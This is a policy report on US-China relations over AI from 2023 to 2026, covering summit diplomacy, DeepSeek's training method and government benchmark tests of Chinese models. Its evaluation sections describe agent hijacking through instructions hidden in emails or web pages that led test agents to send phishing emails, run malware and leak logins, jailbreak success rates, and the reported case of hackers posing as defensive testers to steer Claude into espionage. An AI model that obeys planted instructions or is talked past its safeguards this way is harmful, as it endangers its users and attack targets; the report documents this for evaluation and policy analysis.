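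On 15 November 2023 Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The two governments described the purpose differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the talks were to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve safety. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists AI talks among areas for cooperation, without mentioning risk or safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement modest and noted that the form and content of the talks were still unclear.

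Xi also complained at Woodside about export controls, investment screening and sanctions. He told Biden that stifling China's technology was "nothing but a move to contain" the country's development.

Chinese officials had grounds to suspect that the safety talks were part of that containment, because the administration proposing them had also announced that it wanted the largest possible lead in chips. Their published accounts of these meetings did not describe the talks that way. The worry persisted two years later, in May 2026, when Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, wrote that China would not accept a passive place in risk-assessment or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), a newsletter article on Chinese expert opinion, summarises Cai's essay along with several others.

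### Geneva, 14 May 2024

Two officials led the American delegation to Geneva: Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also sent staff. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

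The two governments had announced different agendas. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), issued the day before, described talks on "risk and safety". According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese Foreign Ministry listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which left room for export controls.

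Afterwards each government published its own summary. The American summary is a second White House statement by Watson (2024). Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the Chinese summary.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI must be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" for the world to benefit from it | AI should be beneficial, safe and fair |
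| Global rules | Keep building a global consensus | The United Nations should take the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Next steps | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed at Woodside |

Neither summary mentions the other side's complaint. The Americans did not specify what misuse they meant, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests surveillance, disinformation and human rights. If so, the Americans were objecting more to how the Chinese state used AI, which Beijing regards as its own business, than to what criminals or terrorists might do with Chinese models.

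Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames the poor result on mismatched teams. Singer says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. China-US Focus likewise reports that the Chinese delegates tried to reverse the tightening of American technology limits. A "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington would ease chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, made no progress in 2024. Singer supports talks but thinks this trade should be rejected again.

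The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) gives a different account of the American team, describing the talks as the work of generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff, with technical expertise "sorely lacking". The official participant lists don't show whether this is right. Both American leaders were policy officials, but the Commerce Department housed the US AI Safety Institute, and the Chinese delegation included the science ministry and the country's main AI regulator. The accounts agree more closely on China's choice of leader. Yang's department handles relations with the United States, so Beijing seems to have treated the meeting at least partly as bilateral diplomacy.

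China could also get much of what it wanted by attending the talks, even without an agreement. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing hoped to gain insight and influence from such discussions, and to look like a responsible power.

### Why no second round followed

China Daily (2024) reported that Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, agreed in Beijing in August 2024 to follow the Geneva meeting with a second one "at an appropriate time". The second meeting never took place, and the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

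The Asia Society attributes this to weak institutions. Neither country had a body with both the expertise to test frontier models and the authority to make commitments about them. The channel therefore depended on a few officials, and both it and Center's post disappeared when the Biden administration left office in January 2025.

That explains why the talks did not continue under the new government better than it explains the eight months before the change. The officials who had arranged the first meeting six months after Woodside were still in place then. The shortage of time before the American election probably played a part. Presumably it also mattered that the two sides had nothing to negotiate, since the Chinese had asked for relief from export controls and the Americans had ruled it out. RSIS (2024), a Singaporean research institute, had also warned after Geneva that AI talks could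 not be fully separated from the state of the wider relationship.

### Two United Nations resolutions

The two governments cooperated more smoothly at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping countries build their capacity to use the technology.

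General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations, and these two concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI, particularly to developing countries. China could therefore back the American text without accepting limits on its models, and the United States could back the Chinese text without giving up any export controls. Co-sponsorship did at least show that officials could work on each other's drafts while they were quarrelling about chips.

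### The Lima statement

On 16 November 2024, at their last meeting as presidents, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. This time the two governments' accounts almost match. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) use the same wording on nuclear weapons, which suggests that officials had negotiated it beforehand. This agreement remained the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries until the summits of 2026.

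The presidents left most practical questions open. They did not define "human control", and they mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves out the systems that inform it. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a leader with ten minutes to respond would still make the decision, but almost everything the leader knew would have come from that system. The presidents also did not provide for checking compliance or for further talks. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua, later argued that a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications was unrealistic. Sun instead proposed more detailed risk assessments and controls, and wanted to include other nuclear powers.

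Discussing the statement with reporters, Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to AI, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He saw a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces", and said "you need to start somewhere". A reporter pointed out that China had refused earlier that year to sign a text from Seoul, which the reporter described as ruling out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing and, when pressed, said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside.

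### Why Lima succeeded where Geneva stalled

The Lima statement required little of either side, and neither government had to open laboratories or missile bases to inspectors. The United States had pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons use. China's military had made no such pledge, but *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) quotes Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, calling strict human control "a low bar to clear".

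The statement also left the balance of forces unchanged. China had about 500 warheads in January 2024 and the United States had 3,708 in its stockpile, according to figures cited by RSIS. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months before Lima. A cap on warheads might have locked China into having the smaller arsenal, whereas a rule about who decides to launch applies equally to arsenals of any size. Sullivan similarly distinguished arms control, which concerns the number and location of weapons, from efforts to prevent mistakes and miscalculation.

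The same reasoning applies to AI. If the United States had traded chips for safety commitments, it would have narrowed a lead it wanted to extend, in return for precautions on models it did not yet fear. Limits on development without chips in return would have required China to stay behind. Agreeing to keep humans in control of nuclear launches avoided both problems, because an accidental nuclear war would be a disaster for both countries regardless of which had the better AI.

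At Lima, Xi again attacked the American "small yard, high fences" policy of strict controls on a limited range of technologies, and Biden defended it. They still agreed on nuclear weapons, because neither made that agreement depend on settling the chip dispute.

Biden's statement suggests that a government that thinks it is far ahead will accept rules that do not reduce its lead, and that its rival will accept them if they do not confirm that it is behind. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because it is a single statement by a departing president, and his wish to leave a legacy may have helped produce it. Exchanges on how to test models might have met both conditions in 2024, but the officials who could have tried them never met a second time.

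## 2025: DeepSeek's release and two national plans

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. OpenAI had introduced the first reasoning models only four months earlier. Specialists had been following DeepSeek, but its success was unexpected in the wider American debate, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025). A week after the release, Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, had the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history.

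### What R1 showed

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how the company trained the model. They started with V3-Base, a language model that DeepSeek had finished in December 2024, and gave it questions whose answers a computer could check, such as competition mathematics. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded the correct ones. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers that did better than the rest of their group:

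advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 answers are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their scores are identical and the model has nothing to learn from. The method therefore strengthens abilities that the starting model already has to some degree.

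DeepSeek trained this first version, R1-Zero, without any worked examples of reasoning. During training, its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added about 800,000 worked examples and more training to produce R1. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME and did better than 96 percent of human competitors on a programming contest site.

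DeepSeek published R1's weights and a working training method, whereas OpenAI had kept its own method secret. DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train smaller models that run on cheaper hardware. After January 2025, any well-equipped laboratory could build a reasoning model.

### What R1 did not show

DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, and later reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000. The total of about $5.9 million is tiny by American standards. But both figures are based on an assumed rental rate of $2 per chip-hour, and they exclude salaries and the earlier research and experiments behind V3. They cover only the cost of repeating the successful runs, which is much lower than the cost of building a company that can do them.

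R1 also did not show that China could manage without American chips. DeepSeek trained it on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export rules and that Washington restricted a year later. American officials investigated whether DeepSeek had also obtained more powerful chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The allegation remained unproven in October 2025, according to *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls.

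Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and was little better than V3 at software engineering. They also found that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say they did not add this material deliberately, but OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models. R1 was therefore good evidence that a Chinese company could follow OpenAI quickly, but much weaker evidence that it could have reached the same point first.

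### How each capital read it

Trump called R1 "a wake-up call", and his AI adviser, David Sacks, cited it as a reason to regulate American developers less. Fist, a technology policy researcher, testified to the House science committee that DeepSeek's dependence on Nvidia gave the United States leverage, while Stoyanovich, a computer scientist, testified that DeepSeek had shown that advanced models needed only relatively modest resources.

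John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the shortage of computing power had probably prompted some of DeepSeek's efficiency gains. This does not mean that export controls failed, because a shortage can make engineers more inventive and still leave them with a worse model than they would have built with more chips.

Beijing treated DeepSeek as a national success, although the company had received little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a high-level symposium, and by March at least 72 local government agencies had adopted versions of its models. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the government also used open release in its diplomacy, contrasting Chinese openness with American export controls. R1 probably made Beijing less willing to accept limits on development in exchange for chips, since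 a Chinese company had come close to the frontier without such a deal.

### An American agency tests DeepSeek

On 30 September CAISI published the first comprehensive US government comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. It tested the original R1, the May update to R1, and V3.1, released in August, against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*).

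NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December, lists many of the scores. These are percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Better of GPT-5 and Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1 (January) | DeepSeek V3.1 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.4 | 54.8 |
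| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 77.6 |

DeepSeek had almost caught up on general knowledge, but on both hacking benchmarks the best American model solved over 80 percent more tasks than V3.1. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed that "American AI dominates". However, DeepSeek's score on Cybench had more than doubled in seven months. The American model gpt-oss, which is also free to download, beat V3.1 on both hacking benchmarks, making it the more dangerous of the two for hacking.

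In its paper, DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 49.2 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, nearly twice CAISI's figure. The difference probably comes mostly from the software each tester used to run the model, which can greatly affect scores on such tasks. Scores from different testers are therefore a poor basis for measuring a lag.

CAISI also tested resistance to misuse. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of tricking a model past its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Another test measured whether agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, could be hijacked. NIST defines agent hijacking as an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely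 to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

Guo and colleagues rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, about equal to that of an OpenAI model from May 2024. They report that a separate risk control system raises it to a high standard. But a criminal who downloads the weights can run the model without that system.

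### A government marking its rival's work

Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the evaluation a "political hit piece". Hartford, who makes AI models without safeguards, pointed out that CAISI had found no hidden malicious code, that outsiders could not check its private benchmarks and that it had not tested American models for American bias. Hartford also accused CAISI of blurring the difference between sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China and running a downloaded model locally. These are reasonable objections to how officials presented the results, but they do little to explain the gap between 94 and 8 percent. Hartford was wrong to say that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because CAISI had tested gpt-oss.

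The political part of the evaluation would be hardest for Beijing to accept. CAISI faulted DeepSeek's models for repeating inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, but Chinese law requires AI services to respect political limits. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November, the model agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Any joint testing programme would probably have to leave this subject out.

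Some of CAISI's findings on Chinese models have been favorable. In NIST's 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI reported that no publicly available hijacking attack had succeeded against the model.

Politicians and analysts used the DeepSeek results to support restrictions. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Representative Darin LaHood hoped they would help a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices. FDD noted how much DeepSeek had improved despite export controls and concluded that Washington should broaden them. A later article in Just Security cited CAISI's work while urging the United States to "degrade China's AI developers". Lutnick had used the same results to show that DeepSeek was far behind. Supporters of controls could thus treat a large US lead as proof that the controls worked and a small one as proof that they were too weak.

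Meinhardt and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the weak safeguards. They argued that because people all over the world use Chinese models, anyone who wants to reduce the risks will probably have to deal with Chinese laboratories and regulators. They suggested discussing incident reporting and risk management, since such discussions need not reveal sensitive technical knowledge.

### Four to eight months

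The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. It did not compare countries, but most of the leading open models were by then Chinese. The four-month figure came from a general index of benchmark scores. The eight-month figure, an upper bound, came from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks models can complete. The institute suggested that the estimates may differ because developers behind the frontier tune their models more heavily to well-known benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks. CAISI's scores fit the second explanation, since V3.1 did much better at answering questions than at hacking.

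The institute also estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling about every eight months. If open models follow the same trend, one that is eight months behind the leader can complete tasks half as long, and one that is four months behind can complete tasks about 70 percent as long.

### Two plans in one week

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, and China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July. The table uses the text of the US plan from *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, and the text of the Chinese plan from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025).

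| Subject | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Win the race and close gaps in chip controls | Remove "technology barriers" and help developing countries |
| Open models | Promote American ones, partly for their strategic value | Build open-source communities across borders, with safety guidelines |
| International bodies | Counter Chinese influence in them | Make the United Nations the main channel |
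| Severe risks | Test models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons | Sort risks into tiers, test models and share information about threats |

Washington's support for open models was partly a response to Chinese success. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American developers for 15.8 percent. OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models two weeks after the American plan. Competition with China thus made the United States more willing to accept the risks of models that nobody can withdraw after release.

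The American plan acknowledges that a lead is temporary. It describes the dangers of American frontier models as a likely preview of what foreign adversaries will have "in the near future", and therefore directs agencies to test American models for dangerous abilities and gather intelligence on foreign projects. This work would give Washington some warning of what Chinese models will soon be able to do, but would not affect how Chinese developers release them.

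China's plan is vaguer about the dangers and names no type of weapon, but it proposes more cooperation, including joint emergency responses and mutual recognition of safety assessments. CNBC's *China releases AI action plan days after the U.S* (2025) reports that Li Qiang also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. Washington was unlikely to join a body designed by Beijing, since the US plan criticises Chinese influence in existing ones. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) makes a similar point about American relations with other countries. Neither plan proposes direct talks between the two governments.

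### China's safety bodies and frameworks

China also gained new safety institutions in 2025. The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted in February, around the time of an international AI summit in Paris. Its members include Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The association has no power over companies and cannot negotiate for the government.

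In July, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks, including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. It resembles the safety policies of some American developers. Yellow lines mark capabilities that call for stronger precautions, and red lines mark risks that developers should not accept.

Chinese standards bodies moved in the same direction in September, when they revised the official AI Safety Governance Framework. The new version pays more attention to loss of control, the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and flaws that pass from open models to everything built on them. By the end of 2025, Chinese experts and officials were describing severe risks in terms familiar to American safety researchers.

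Developers follow both frameworks voluntarily. The binding rules apply mainly to AI services for the Chinese public. Providers of many such services must pass a security assessment and register their models, and since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. The assessments focus on forbidden content and data handling. No Chinese rule required developers to test, before publishing a model's weights, whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. US federal law did not require this either, and Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report safety tests to the government. Neither government therefore had a domestic rule on severe risks that could serve as a model for a joint one.

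### Espionage with an American model

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a handful of decisions in each operation. The hackers had split the attacks into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

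Beijing rejected the accusation and said that China opposed hacking. Anthropic had published little technical evidence with which outsiders could check who was responsible.

If Anthropic was right, Chinese state hackers chose an American model over Chinese ones they could have downloaded for free, which fits the wide gap in CAISI's hacking scores. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, investigated it and closed the accounts, which nobody could have done if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers. As open models improve, hackers will have less reason to risk detection by using a closed one.

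However, the case did little to support the argument for cooperation. An incident channel is much less useful when one government suspects the other of being the attacker than when both want to stop the same attacker.

### Busan and the missing AI talks

The two governments held no official talks on AI in 2025, even though Chinese models came much closer to American ones than Washington had expected, and a closer race makes an agreement more valuable in a stag hunt. The main reason was probably that both governments saw R1 as news about how far China was behind. Washington took it as a reason to compete harder, while Beijing took it as evidence that its strategy of catching up was working. Chinese models were not yet capable enough to frighten either government, and the most serious known attack of the year had involved an American model.

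The new US administration also distrusted the subject of AI safety. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance criticised excessive concern with safety and warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. For much of the year, the US and Chinese governments dealt with each other mainly over the trade war.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed on a truce in the trade war. The United States halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. It also suspended for a year a rule extending export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. China promised to buy American soybeans and suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. The presidents planned to visit each other's countries in 2026.

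They settled almost nothing about AI. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among promising areas for cooperation, along with telephone fraud and infectious diseases, while the White House concentrated on trade. Trump said they had not discussed Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line of chips.

In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. This offered China some of the relief from chip controls it had sought at Geneva, but Washington announced no Chinese safety commitment in return.

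## 2026: how close Chinese models have come

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between almost level with American ones and eight months behind. The smallest gaps came from users' votes and well-known benchmarks, and the largest from an American agency that used some unpublished tests. Governments focused on the models' hacking abilities. By the end of the year, models that anyone could download performed as well on some hacking tests as American systems from April and June.

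### Votes and public benchmarks

Stanford University's annual AI Index concluded in April that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had largely closed. According to an AI-generated summary in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, the best Chinese model, by 2.7 percent in preference ratings in March 2026.

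A percentage is a poor way to describe this gap because the ratings have no natural zero. Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, so its lead was about 40 points. If the rating site added 1,000 points to every model, the lead would shrink to 1.6 percent without any change in the models. The usual formula for such ratings turns the 40 points into a share of votes:

share preferring the leader = 1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) = 0.56

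Voters choosing between the two would therefore pick Opus 4.6 about 56 percent of the time.

The 40-point lead can also be expressed in months. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 had 1,400 points and trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4 percent, which puts o1 at about 1,406. The American rating rose by some 97 points over the next 13 months, and at that pace 40 points takes a little over five months. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two dates and rating sites sometimes recalibrate their scales. But it shows that models can be near parity and still several months behind. The rating gap also grew from about 6 points to 40 during this period, although headlines described it as closing.

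Public benchmarks gave a similar result in the autumn. *DeepSeek's New V4.1 Flash Model* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix News, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, put the gap at 3 percent on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles. The gap had been 15 percent earlier in the year and about 9 percent in May. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. However, DeepSeek's model lost 14 percent more points than Anthropic's, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

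In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth on the testing company Artificial Analysis's general index, three points behind the best American model, according to the South Korean newspaper article *Chinese AI in Close Pursuit of the US* (Park, 2026). *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### CAISI's eight months

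CAISI got a much larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It used nine benchmarks and gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. These are some of the scores CAISI published on 1 May, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
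| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |

CAISI combined the results into one scale, much as Epoch AI does. V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A model's odds of solving a task increase tenfold with every 400 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time.

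DeepSeek's own technical report rated V4 Pro about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. The six-month disagreement therefore comes mostly from the choice of tests.

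Tuning to familiar tests may explain part of it, since V4 Pro did badly on the last two benchmarks in the table, whose tasks are private. But the model also did badly on the hacking exercises, which came from a public website. Like PortBench, these exercises require a long series of actions, and DeepSeek's models already seemed weaker at such work in 2025.

However, V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare them. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

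CAISI's next estimate of the lag was shorter. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December, and about equal in hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. That is a lag of six months overall and four in hacking. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42 percent on PortBench, well below Opus 4.8's 61 percent and no better than V4 Pro.

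Hacking, one of the areas in which DeepSeek's models were furthest behind in 2025, was one of those in which GLM-5.2's lag was shortest.

### Britain's comparison of hacking skills

UK AISI reached a similar result in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that call for ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, from five months earlier.

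The institute also tested the models on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even at release.

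UK AISI's headline estimate of the lag is therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro, which lagged by more than seven months on the simulated network. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long task.

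The institute probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But a real company would be harder to attack than the institute's ranges, which had no defenders watching for intruders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

The costs varied even more than the scores. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost:

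| Model | Cost of one run |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 |

On short tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Someone attacking many poorly defended targets might well prefer the cheaper model, even if it were several months behind.

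In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that the British institute had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps, so its four-month lag gave little indication of how soon a Chinese model would make similar ones.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Before Moonshot published them, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared a week after the model's release.

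The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

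On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had done so in six and seven of ten.

That single success matters more for judging how capable the model is than the average does for judging how far it lags. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts are too few to establish the true rate, and on a real network the failures might alert someone. Still, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access.

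The 44-point difference on ExploitBench measures the models' ability, not what criminals can use. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which are on for ordinary customers. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The agencies could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and is unusually uncertain.

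### GLM-5.3 and the April jump

A Chinese company took about four months to produce a model close to Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

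Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, another test of work with software flaws, and 54.4 percent on ExploitBench. The CyberGym score was slightly higher than the 83.8 percent that Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored on its debut in June. Z.ai also worked with universities and Chinese security firms to find 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects using the model, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Defenders could use the same ability to repair their software.

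Others broadly confirmed the improvement. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled since the previous version, the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *Chinese Open AI Model GLM-5.3* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that the model, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, so the comparison of safeguards deserves some caution, but its finding about GLM-5.3's ability fits the other evidence.

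On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 nearly caught up with one American generation but stayed well behind the next. It scored 54.4 percent, close to the 57.2 percent CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. By July, the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 itself, and differences between testers' set-ups can easily move a score by a few points. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21.4 percent in one CAISI publication and 24.4 percent in the joint test.

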